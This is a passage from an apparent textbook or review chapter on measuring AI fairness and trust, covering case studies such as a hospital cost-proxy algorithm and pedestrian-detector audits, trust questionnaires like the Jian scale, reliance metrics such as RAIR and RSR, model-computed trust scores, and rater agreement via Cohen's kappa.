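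The purpose of a system should decide which fairness measure matters. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that leads to a second examination, because a missed case is the main harm. For a decision to detain someone, it suggests equal false positive rates, because each false positive means a person is detained unnecessarily. For a score that a doctor reads against a single threshold, it recommends calibration, because otherwise the same score would mean different things for different patients.

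This is sensible advice, and the mathematics does not rule it out. Chouldechova's analysis of sentencing shows how to calculate the stakes. If a high-risk label adds 12 months to a sentence, a gap of 15 percentage points in false positive rates means that people in one group who would not have reoffended serve an average of 1.8 months more than their counterparts in the other. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. There, a false positive gives someone support they don't need, and the people with reason to complain are those wrongly rated low-risk. The same gap in false positive rates can therefore mean opposite things, and the choice still depends on whose harm people consider worse.

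Some philosophers and statisticians deny that equal false positive rates measure fairness. One way to equalise the rates is to use a different cut-off for each group, so that two people with the same risk get different treatment. Another is to make the predictions worse. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) demonstrates the second way by degrading the risk scores of black defendants and detaining everyone with an estimated risk above 25%. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the scores for black defendants were barely better than random. An auditor who looked only at false positive rates would record an improvement, even though the court would be choosing which black defendants to detain almost at random instead of detaining those who posed the greatest risk.

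### Cost as a stand-in for illness

All the group formulas depend on correct records of who is ill or who reoffended. If those records are biased, a system can satisfy a formula and still treat people unfairly. The most thorough demonstration of this is the study behind Jacobs and Wallach's example of hospital software that used past costs as a stand-in for need.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained a commercial program's inputs and predictions, along with the patients' later health records, from a large academic hospital. Outsiders rarely get all three. By industry estimates, such programs score about 200 million Americans a year to find patients who need extra nursing and appointments. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile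 of risk for this extra care, and asked family doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The researchers knew that a program usually cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They chose calibration because the hospital used the score to rank patients by need, so patients with equal scores should have been equally ill. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

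The program predicted costs, which understated Black patients' needs. In the whole sample, Black patients had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients but cost only 12% more. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. A program can therefore predict costs accurately for both groups but be badly wrong about illness for one of them.

Demographic parity, a different fairness metric, would have led to the opposite conclusion, that the program favoured Black patients. They made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected, so the program picked them about one and a half times as often as White patients.

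The study covers one hospital, and the count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in. It omits undiagnosed diseases, so the true gap may be larger if Black patients see doctors less often. The researchers also used laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's opinion, and found, for example, that Black patients had higher average blood sugar. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms*, a short summary of the research, reports that changing what the program predicted reduced the bias by 84%, which suggests that the bias came mostly from the choice of target.

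Developers of other clinical models can look for the same fault. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, piloted on models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, includes the question of whether the predicted outcome is a suitable proxy for patients' health or needs. It also covers problems with a model's inputs. For example, one stroke model relied on colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which have little to do with strokes but identify people who use a lot of health care. Such a model may work less well for patients who seldom see a doctor.

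In *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, an academic organisation commented on SOFA, another widely used score, which measures organ failure in very ill patients. It said that several studies had found SOFA to mispredict deaths among Black and White patients, in a pattern likely to divert resources away from Black patients. This is weaker evidence than Obermeyer and colleagues' measurements because it is one respondent's summary and gives no figures.

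Jacobs and Wallach apply the same scrutiny to fairness. Most fairness formulas are reliable because they are ratios of counts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) lists a harder test from their framework, which is whether a measurement supports what people already know about the construct. The hospital program would have satisfied demographic parity, although the sicker patients were getting less help than their illness warranted.

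Convergent validity is the expectation that sound measures of one construct agree. If two anxiety questionnaires rank the same patients in opposite orders, a psychologist will suspect that at least one is faulty. But equal precision and equal error rates can give conflicting results for the same tool even when neither measure is faulty, because the conflict is mathematically unavoidable. It is more plausible that they measure different things that people call fairness.

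### Audits of pedestrian detectors

In driving, most fairness audits compare miss rates (1 minus recall), the share of pedestrians in each group whom the software fails to detect. Auditors usually can't compare false positives across groups, because an object mistaken for a person, such as a lamp post, has no age or skin tone. This leaves half of "equal error rates" unmeasured, but the conflict between precision and error rates also rarely comes up, and the arguments are mostly about data.

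Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, paid online workers to sort pedestrians in American street images into lighter and darker skin tones. They compared the groups on average precision, which combines precision and recall over many cut-offs. The models scored between 4% and 10% higher on lighter-skinned people. However, the test images contained only 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians large enough to label. The researchers calculated that they would need about 12,000 and 4,000 respectively to confirm a gap of five points. Finding the same pattern in the larger training set and in various models gave them some confidence in the result.

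In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on four sets of street images. Two annotators labelled pedestrians by sex and as children or adults, and agreed closely. For skin tone, the researchers used the 3,513 training labels that Wilson and colleagues had collected. In a later revision, retitled *Bias Behind the Wheel*, one of the main results almost disappeared.

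| Groups compared | Average gap in miss rate, first version | Average gap, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Children and adults | 19.67 points | 20.14 points |
| Women and men | 1.10 points | 1.19 points |
| Women and men at night | 3.50 points | 3.37 points |
| Darker and lighter skin | 7.52 points | 0.44 points |

In the first version, two of the eight detectors had gaps of about 30 points by skin tone, while the average gap across the other six was about a quarter of a point, which was already a reason for caution. In the revised results for dry weather, those two detectors missed slightly fewer darker-skinned pedestrians than lighter-skinned ones. By then King's College London had publicised the original finding in a press release, *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists*. Wilson and colleagues' finding of a difference in average precision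 for other models still stands, but the two studies together don't establish a general gap in detection by skin tone.

The gap for children is much more robust. In the first version, all eight detectors missed more children than adults, and the difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and image set. Because there were only 591 labelled children against 19,524 adults, Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with as few as a fifth of the adults, and the gap hardly changed. A likely cause is that children take up fewer pixels and detectors are bad at detecting small objects. Even if this is the cause, a car that fails to detect a child is still dangerous.

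Small samples can also hide a gap. Li and colleagues found that three of four specialised detectors no longer had a significant age gap in rain, and suggested that rain might reduce bias slightly. But the average gap was 21.6 points in rain and 21.3 in dry weather. Every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, as one would expect from a sample of about 20 children.

A detector with a smaller gap between groups can still be worse for both. In the revised data, a detector called Faster R-CNN missed about 5% of adults and 26% of children, while another, CSP, missed 38% and 50%. CSP's gap is smaller whether measured as a difference or a ratio, yet it misses nearly twice as many children. Auditors therefore need to report each group's miss rate as well as the difference.

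In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) worked around the shortage of labels by studying posture. A program used marked joint positions to determine whether each of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities had their legs together, their elbows bent or their side to the camera. At a moderate confidence cut-off, the average miss rate of eight detectors was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with their legs together, who are often standing still at a crossing. It was 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, than for people seen from behind. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by about 21 points, compared with about 5 for an eye, an ear or the nose.

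The direction of the posture gaps stayed the same when the researchers kept only the larger figures, so distance does not explain them. Detectors with lower miss rates generally had smaller gaps, and the most accurate one had the smallest, contrary to the common belief that fairness requires giving up accuracy. The age gaps of Faster R-CNN and CSP do not fit this pattern. Posture is not a social group in the usual sense, and people have no legal right to be detected equally well in every posture, but the measurements are directly useful for safety, and the sample is large enough to make them precise.

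A car can also detect everyone and still stop more readily for some people than for others, as human drivers do. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, cite an American study in which Black pedestrians waited 32% longer to cross. Because some developers want to use language models to make driving decisions, the researchers had a model describe real street images, removed any mention of the pedestrian's sex, and kept 3,157 scenes in which someone was about to cross. They asked four language models whether the car should stop in each scene, then asked again after adding only a detail about the person, such as sex, religion or disability. This comes close to a direct test of individual fairness, because the two pedestrians differ only in something that should not matter.

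A small model, Qwen-3, stopped for 92% of pedestrians when the text did not mention their sex, but for only 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of paralysed pedestrians and for nearly all others. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women than for men, and the differences in GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, were mostly too small to be significant. Yoldas and colleagues tested the models on written descriptions, not in any company's car. A vehicle would combine such a model with other software, and its camera would not supply a written description of a pedestrian's religion. The results are a reason to run this test on any model before it controls a car, but they are not an estimate of how cars on the road behave.

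### Whether numbers are enough

Chouldechova describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". In *Fair by design*, Kaas, Burr and colleagues (2024) develop this into a criticism of fairness metrics in general. They argue, among other things, that developers can game the metrics. A company whose hiring software discriminates against women could add a rule that it must pick one woman for every man. The software would then pick equal numbers of women and men, but it would still assess women's applications as poorly as before.

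Fairness metrics also tend to cover only the people the system makes predictions about. In a hospital those are the patients, so the metrics leave out any unfairness to the doctors who have to use the system. Developers usually calculate the metrics shortly before release, after they have chosen the data and target. Kaas and colleagues found no widely agreed way to choose among the metrics, so developers can pick one that makes their system look fair. Northpointe has never made public its reasons for preferring the measures on which COMPAS did well.

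The case for metrics is that outsiders can check them. Kaas and colleagues accept this, writing that quantification "can be a powerful means of justification or assurance". ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about what fairness requires, but because the data were public, Chouldechova could establish what COMPAS did and why the two sides got different answers. Li and colleagues published figures precise enough to show that two detectors accounted for the skin-tone gap. Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients had a quarter more chronic conditions than White patients with the same score, which no patient or doctor at the hospital they studied could have discovered from individual cases. One of Li's co-authors, Jie Zhang, has called for regulation under which the safety of driving systems "can be measured objectively, especially when it comes to fairness".

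These positions are largely compatible. A metric can prove that a particular disparity exists, and a regulator can set a limit on it, but somebody must first argue that this is the disparity that matters. Kaas and colleagues want developers to present that argument as an assurance case, a structured set of claims, each with its evidence, that others can inspect and dispute. Engineers already use assurance cases for safety. *Fair by design* gives the example of a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The developers would justify their choice of patients, data and fairness metric at each stage of the work, and report the metric's value as one piece of evidence among several.

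Bringing in human judges helps with that argument, but it doesn't remove the mathematical constraint. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their result applies equally to risk scores that people assign. If a hospital replaced the tool in the worked example with doctors who flagged patients with 80% precision and 80% recall in both groups, healthy people in group A would still get four times as many false alarms as those in group B.

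## Questionnaire and behavioural studies of trust

Trust is an attitude, so researchers have to ask people about it or infer it from what they do and how their bodies react, whereas an auditor can calculate a fairness metric from a system's records alone. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found 16 kinds of questionnaire, nine behavioural measures and four physiological ones in use. These measures can give different results, partly because they capture different stages in how someone comes to depend on a machine.

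### Theories of trust

Researchers have no standard definition of trust. *Supplementary Materials for "How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?"* lists the definitions used in about 80 studies. Only nine studies used Lee and See's definition and only five used that of Mayer and colleagues, although these are among the most influential accounts of trust.

In 1995, Mayer and colleagues defined trust between people at work as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", whether or not the first party can monitor or control the second. Kohn and colleagues divide Mayer's account into six parts, which a driver's first weeks with a self-steering car can illustrate. She starts with a general propensity to trust. She then judges the car's trustworthiness by its ability (whether it steers well), integrity (whether it follows principles she accepts) and benevolence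 (whether it acts in her interests). These judgements feed her trust, which is an attitude. Her trust and the risk she perceives both affect her risk-taking, such as looking away from the road, which she may do in light traffic but not in snow. The outcome changes her opinion of the car for the next trip.

Trust itself is an attitude, and it is only one of the six parts. Most questionnaires measure a mixture of trust and the judgements that lead to it, while a log of the driver's actions records risk-taking.

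Lee and See adapted this account to machines in 2004. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. A machine has no motives, so they replaced ability, integrity and benevolence with performance (how well it works), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it).

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is. A driver who trusts a steering system too much may stop watching the road in heavy rain, when the system often fails, while a driver who trusts a reliable system too little will leave it switched off and lose the benefit. More trust is therefore not always better, so a manufacturer cannot demonstrate an improvement just by reporting that its customers' trust has risen.

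Calibration is difficult to measure because trust and reliability have different units. Suppose drivers give a car an average trust score of 5.2 out of 7, and the car completes 94% of its lane changes correctly. Those two numbers don't show whether the drivers trust it too much. Researchers can check whether trust rises and falls with a system's reliability, but that is a weaker test.

### The Jian scale

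The best-known questionnaire came from work for the US Air Force that Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) reported in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. A journal article on the scale followed in 2000. Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust: the system is deceptive, it behaves in an underhand way, its actions will do harm, and the respondent is suspicious of it and wary of it. The other seven express trust: the system is dependable, is reliable, has integrity and provides security, and the respondent has confidence in it, can trust it and is familiar with it.

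To get a single score, researchers subtract each distrust answer from 8, so that a high number always means more trust, and then average all 12:

score = [sum of the 7 trust answers + sum of (8 − answer) for the 5 distrust statements] / 12.

Someone who gives 5 to every trust statement and 2 to every distrust statement scores (35 + 30) / 12, or about 5.4.

Jian and colleagues started by finding clusters of words that people associate with trust and distrust. HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review of the scale, points out that Jian and colleagues tested words, but the finished questionnaire consists of statements. The reviewers could not determine whether anyone had tested the statements before publication.

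Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found that the questionnaire skews people's answers towards positive ratings. By then, at least 100 reports had used it unaltered.

The scoring is one possible cause of this. Few people would call a parking aid deceptive or underhand, even if it parks badly. In an extreme case, a driver might give 1 to all seven trust statements, but also give 1 to all five distrust statements because the device is merely useless. The distrust statements are reverse-scored, so the result is (7 + 35) / 12 = 3.5, close to the middle of the scale, even though the driver does not trust the device at all. Researchers can still use the scale to compare two systems, but a score slightly above 4 is not good evidence that people trust a product.

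Combining all 12 answers also assumes that distrust is the opposite of trust. In *To trust or distrust AI*, 1,485 people watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI and filled in the questionnaire. Their answers fitted two separate factors, trust and distrust, better than a single one. If these are separate attitudes, people with different attitudes can get the same average score. A patient who gives 4 to every statement scores 4.0, and so does one who rates a diagnosis app as fairly reliable (5s and 6s on the trust statements) but is very suspicious of it (6s on the distrust statements). However, the two factors may also arise because people respond differently to negatively worded statements.

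Researchers often change the wording of trust questionnaires to suit their experiment. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) warns that altering a validated questionnaire can easily invalidate it. But keeping the original wording can also cause problems. In the pilot for *Humans vs. Robots*, which used videos of a robot arm and a human hand, some participants thought "the system" meant the whole stage set. The researchers replaced "system" with "arm", although they knew of advice against such changes.

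### Shorter and newer questionnaires

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) tested the Jian scale on 270 Americans. Each person read a short story about a self-driving car, a medical diagnosis app or an assistant that recommends phone plans. The system had performed well in half of the stories and badly in the other half. Participants then filled in the Jian scale and answered three questions about whether they would follow the system's recommendation, all on a scale from 1 to 7.

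| Average answer | After poor performance | After good performance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the self-driving car | 2.95 | 4.55 |
| Intention to follow the car | 2.90 | 4.23 |
| Trust in the diagnosis app | 2.66 | 4.66 |
| Intention to follow the app | 2.10 | 5.21 |

The scale clearly distinguished good systems from bad ones. After good performance, people trusted the car and the app about equally, but their willingness to follow the app was one point higher than their willingness to follow the car. Perceived risk may explain the gap, since a car's mistake can kill someone immediately, whereas people have time to get a second opinion before following the app.

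Among people who read that the car had performed well, those who generally trusted machines more also trusted the car more (a correlation of 0.67, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Among those who read that it had performed badly, the correlation was 0.15, too weak to distinguish from chance in a group of 46. A general tendency to trust other people had no clear connection with trust in any of the three systems.

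These participants were members of the public who imagined themselves as drivers or patients. The experiment shows that the scale detects differences between stories, but not how people behave in a moving car or after a worrying diagnosis.

Twelve statements are too many to put to someone every few minutes, so McGrath and colleagues also created a three-statement version, S-TIAS. Respondents rate whether they are confident in the system, whether it is reliable and whether they can trust it. In a test with the phone-plan assistant, the short version averaged 2.66 after poor performance and 5.22 after good performance, compared with 3.45 and 5.05 for the full scale, so scores on the two versions are not interchangeable. The full scale may have given the poor assistant a higher score because people disliked it but did not think it deceptive.

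The short version has no statement about integrity, but it still detected a loss of trust when the assistant put paid-for plans at the top of its list without telling the user. It can show that trust has fallen but not why. Other researchers have adopted it. Participants in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) answered the three statements twice, once about an AI tool's answers and once about the supporting information provided with them.

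Several newer questionnaires are meant for chatbots and similar systems. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) started from 63 statements in older scales and added material from 12 interviews and two focus groups. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (2026) began with 14 statements, some on subjects the Jian scale leaves out, such as warmth and whether the system provides traceable sources.

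New data also cast doubt on whether people apply all of Mayer's categories to AI. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) analysed answers to an 11-statement scale with separate parts for benevolence, integrity and competence. It merged benevolence and integrity because their correlation was 0.966, meaning that people were in effect giving one answer to both. This fits Kohn and colleagues' view that these categories translate badly from people to machines.

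According to Kohn and colleagues, researchers use questions they wrote themselves even more often than the Jian scale, and typically ask just one, about how much the person trusts the system. A single question is quick and may work well, but results are hard to compare when studies word it differently. Researchers usually give long questionnaires at the end of a task, so a driver who lost confidence halfway and then regained it may report only the final state. One alternative is to ask people repeatedly whether their trust has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

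### Following advice and taking over

Researchers can also observe what people do. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two common measures, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds the weight of advice, which is useful when the answer is a number. If a doctor puts a patient's risk at 20%, the software's estimate is 40% and the doctor changes the estimate to 25%, the weight of advice is 5 / 20 = 0.25.

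| Measure | How researchers calculate it | What else can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the machine's, out of all answers | The person may have reached the same answer alone |
| Switch fraction | Changes to the machine's answer, out of all cases where the first answer differed | Confidence in one's own ability |
| Weight of advice | (Final − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) | Certainty about the first estimate |
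| Verification | How often the person checks the machine's work | The time a check takes, or boredom |
| Intervention | How often the person takes over | Workload, training and perceived risk |
| Response time | Delay before reacting to an alarm or failure | Alertness |

Behavioural measures are easy to collect because the software can log them during the task, and they don't depend on people's ability to describe their own attitudes. But it is hard to infer trust from people's actions, since they also follow a machine for other reasons, such as a heavy workload. Timing is especially ambiguous. A quick decision to accept advice suggests trust, but so does a slow reaction to an alarm, because someone who trusts the machine may not be ready to step in. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on response time as mixed.

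Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that people hand over a task when their trust in the machine exceeds their confidence in doing it themselves. They therefore asked about both trust and self-confidence. For example, an experienced surgeon and a trainee could trust a system equally but use it very differently because they differ in self-confidence.

Driving provides some of the clearer evidence that behaviour reflects attitudes. Kohn and colleagues cite experiments with an automated parking system in which drivers' interventions were associated with how much they distrusted the system. Taking over is stronger evidence of a driver's attitude than doing nothing, because it takes effort. But a driver may also take over because a child has run behind the car, so researchers need to record what was happening at the time.

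### Gaze and skin conductance

When a car steers itself, the driver can monitor it by watching the road, and an eye tracker can record where the driver looks many times a second. Researchers define areas such as the road and the instrument panel, then measure how often and for how long the driver looks at each. Kohn and colleagues recommend gaze more strongly than any other physiological measure, partly because recording it does not interrupt the task. They cite work by Hergeth on automated driving in which people who trusted the system more monitored it less.

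Gaze is evidence of trust only when the person has a reason to monitor the machine. A driver who looks out of the windscreen may be admiring the view, and one who looks at a phone may be bored or breaking the rules. A radiologist has to look at the scan to do the job, so the time spent looking at it is weak evidence of how much they trust the software.

Skin conductance is even harder to interpret. Electrodes, usually on the hand, detect the slight increase in sweat that comes with emotional arousal. Someone who trusts a machine should be calmer while it works, but arousal also rises with excitement, workload and stress from other causes. A driver may sweat because of the car's steering or because of an argument with a passenger. Electrodes on the hands also get in the way of tasks that need both hands. Kohn and colleagues advise against relying on skin conductance or heart rate as a main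 measure of trust until researchers have validated them further.

### How closely the measures agree

In McGrath and colleagues' experiment, a statistical model that included trust scores explained 77% of the variation in people's intention to follow the self-driving car, and 88% for the diagnosis app. These figures may be high partly because participants answered the questions about trust and intention within minutes of each other, about the same imaginary system, and partly because the questions were similar. For example, "I can trust the system" is close in meaning to "I would follow the system's recommendation".

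The connection with behaviour is much weaker. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which the correlation between how far people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. The correlation for use of the system's explanations was only 0.26, or about 7% of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the system less.

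A correlation of 0.425 means that, across a large group, people with higher questionnaire scores will follow more advice on average. But it is far too weak to predict what an individual driver or doctor will do.

Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with a validated questionnaire. If a hospital's doctors follow the software's advice more often after an update and also report more trust, increased trust is a plausible explanation. If they follow it more often but their reported trust has not changed, a heavier workload is a more plausible explanation.

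### Appropriate reliance

Neither a high trust score nor a high agreement fraction shows whether people follow the machine at the right moments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure this. About half counted how often people ended up accepting wrong advice or rejecting right advice. This method wrongly counts a doctor as over-relying on the software if the doctor misses a tumour alone and then sees that the software missed it too, because the software did not change the doctor's mind.

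Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used two rates that avoid this problem, and ten of the 22 experiments adopted them. The person gives an answer, sees the machine's advice and then gives a final answer. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the counts behind each rate:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of all cases where the person was wrong at first and the machine was right.
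- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of all cases where the person was right at first and the machine was wrong.

Suppose two doctors, Anna and Ben, both score 5.0 on the Jian scale. They judge whether each of the same 100 scans shows cancer, and give the same first answers. Neither changes an answer when the software agrees with it.

| | Scans | Anna | Ben |
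|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor and software both right at first | 60 | 60 right in the end | 60 right in the end |
| Doctor and software both wrong at first | 10 | 0 right in the end | 0 right in the end |
| Doctor wrong, software right | 20 | Switches in 18 | Switches in 12 |
| Doctor right, software wrong | 10 | Holds firm in 2 | Holds firm in 8 |
| RAIR | | 90% | 60% |
| RSR | | 20% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 100 | 80% | 80% |

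The doctors have the same trust score and the same final accuracy, yet Anna follows the software almost every time it disagrees with her, while Ben is more selective. Anyone who follows advice without regard to its quality will have rates that add up to about 100%, whether by tossing a coin (50% and 50% on average) or by always following the software (100% and 0%). Anna's rates add up to 110% and Ben's to 140%, so Ben is much better at telling good advice from bad. If the software got worse and was right in only 10 of the 30 disagreements, Anna would be right in about 13 of them and Ben in about 22.

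Researchers need both rates because a design change can improve one and worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations showed examples had a higher RAIR than people whose explanations highlighted features of the case, but a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. Those who saw examples may simply have become more willing to follow the machine, whether it was right or wrong.

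*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar problem with using a single combined figure. Adding explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

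The two rates ignore every case in which the person and the machine agreed at first, which is 70 of the 100 scans in the example. They can also be imprecise. Ben's RSR of 80% comes from only ten scans, so his true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Better software makes fewer mistakes, so it takes longer to find out whether doctors would catch them.

Both rates also require a person to give a first answer before seeing the machine's advice. A radiologist can do this before the software's marks appear, but a driver cannot record a steering decision, wait for the car's advice and then steer again. In Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 of the 22 experiments used people without expertise in the task, and seven used a simulated AI system, so most of the published values do not describe professionals at work.

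### Trust scores computed from the model

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, proposed a trust score that involves no users. Their method applies to neural networks that name the object in an image and attach a confidence, *C*, between 0 and 1. Each answer gets a score:

- *C*^α if the answer is right;
- (1 − *C*)^β if it is wrong.

The powers α and β control how strongly the formula rewards confidence in right answers and penalises it in wrong ones. Wong and colleagues set both to 1, so an answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.9 if it is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. They average the scores for each type of object, then across types, to get one figure, NetTrustScore. They tested four well-known networks on 2,500 images.

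| Network | Right answers | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.776 |

The score ranks the networks in the same order as accuracy does, but ResNet-50's lead is smaller because it was the most confident when wrong. The breakdown by object is more useful, because engineers can use it to decide where to look for faults. All four networks did badly on "screen" and "monitor".

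Such a score does not measure how well calibrated the network's confidence is. A network that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated, and its score is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If it always reported 100% confidence, its answers would be no better, but its score would rise to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80. The formula can therefore reward the overconfidence it was meant to penalise. Wong and colleagues suggest increasing β for medical uses, where confident mistakes are more harmful, but this does not solve the problem. With β at 2, the well-calibrated network scores about 0.65 and the overconfident one still scores 0.80.

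Another objection is that the score describes the network's trustworthiness, not anyone's trust. Wong and colleagues use both words for it. They justify the name with a thought experiment about how much we would trust someone who gives wrong answers very confidently, or right answers hesitantly. They assume we would trust both less, and cite psychological studies in which participants thought less of overconfident people after learning how badly they had performed.

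This is a reasonable argument for including confidence in a measure of trustworthiness, but it does not make the result a measure of trust. The thought experiment assumes an observer who knows all the right answers, whereas a patient or driver usually does not. The psychological studies were also about trust in people, and Wong and colleagues did not ask anyone how much they trusted the four networks. The name NetTrustScore would be easier to defend if they could show that the score predicts users' questionnaire answers, or how often users follow a network's advice. They describe their metrics as "by no means perfect".

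*Benchmarking Trust*, by Rutinowski, Klüttermann and colleagues, presents the FRIES Trust Score, which combines ratings of fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. Ten machine-learning researchers used it to rate three models and three datasets, and their ratings overlapped somewhat. This is also a score for trustworthiness, and it depends on ratings of fairness and explainability, whose meanings are disputed.

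Some experts doubt that trustworthiness is a property of software at all. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues conclude that it depends on relationships between people, their expertise and the institutions that use a tool. On this view, a patient who accepts a computer's diagnosis may really be trusting the radiologist who explains it or the hospital that bought the software. The paper draws on a two-day workshop in Berlin in 2022, where 14 academics from medicine, data science, law and other fields discussed AI for cancer imaging and genetics. Because the participants were experts rather than a sample of patients, the paper offers an argument about trust and does not measure it. It also stresses that people need to be confident a tool works as expected, which testers can support with ordinary error rates.

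## Studies that judge a system with human raters and automatic scores

Combining human and machine judgement takes more work than calculating a score, but scores may not be enough on their own. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that people cannot write down some of their goals completely, so a score calculated from the part they did write down will leave something out.

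### Goals that nobody can fully specify

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish this incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty. Engineers can calculate how uncertain they are about a missile's position, but they can't do the same for a danger they haven't thought of. In driving, nobody can list every situation in which a car might fail. People may want a system to be fair without being able to define fairness fully, or may overlook a bias and so never test for it. Developers may also pursue only part of what they want. For example, a program that chooses treatments to control cholesterol may ignore whether patients will keep taking the pills.

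As a remedy, they propose that systems explain their decisions, so that a person can check whether the reasoning is sound, including on points that no metric covers. Suppose a tumour detector has learned to recognise a faint mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on the images of its sickest patients. Its error rates at that hospital would be very low, but a radiologist who saw that it relied on the mark would reject it.

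Doshi-Velez and Kim do not think every system needs explanations. Software that sorts letters by postcode can do without them because its mistakes have minor consequences. Software that keeps aircraft from colliding can also do without them, because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested their solutions in practice. By this reasoning, whether a safety-critical system needs human inspection depends on whether its makers understand the problem well enough to trust their tests.

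The argument shows that scores have gaps, but not that human inspectors will fill them. An inspector can't think of every traffic situation either, and an explanation can be convincing without giving the real cause of a decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers often judged explanations by the standard "you'll know it when you see it", and proposed three levels of evaluation instead.

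| Level | Who takes part | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Doctors diagnose patients with and without the explanations, and researchers count the errors they catch |
| Human-grounded | Ordinary people doing a simpler task | Participants read an explanation and predict what the system will do |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A program calculates a stand-in, such as how few features the model uses |

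Tests with experts on the real task give the strongest evidence, but they are expensive and need careful design. An automatic score is a cheap substitute, but using one makes sense only after experiments with people have shown that it tracks their understanding.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, also want explanations to meet scientific standards before anyone uses them to evaluate a system. The explanations must lead to claims that others can disprove, reproduce and use to make predictions. The radiologist's suspicion about the scanner mark would qualify because it implies that the detector will do worse on another hospital's images, which an ordinary error count can test. This is an attractive way to combine human and automatic assessment, with a person noticing a possible fault and a score showing whether it is real.

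### Measuring agreement

Where there is no accepted right answer, researchers usually check their raters by comparing them with each other. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree. However, two raters who approve nearly everything will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two doctors each check the same 100 chatbot answers and each pass 90 of them. Both pass 83 answers and both fail 3, so they agree on 86%. Two doctors who each passed 90% at random would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.22. If each doctor had passed only 50 answers and they had still agreed on 86, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.72.

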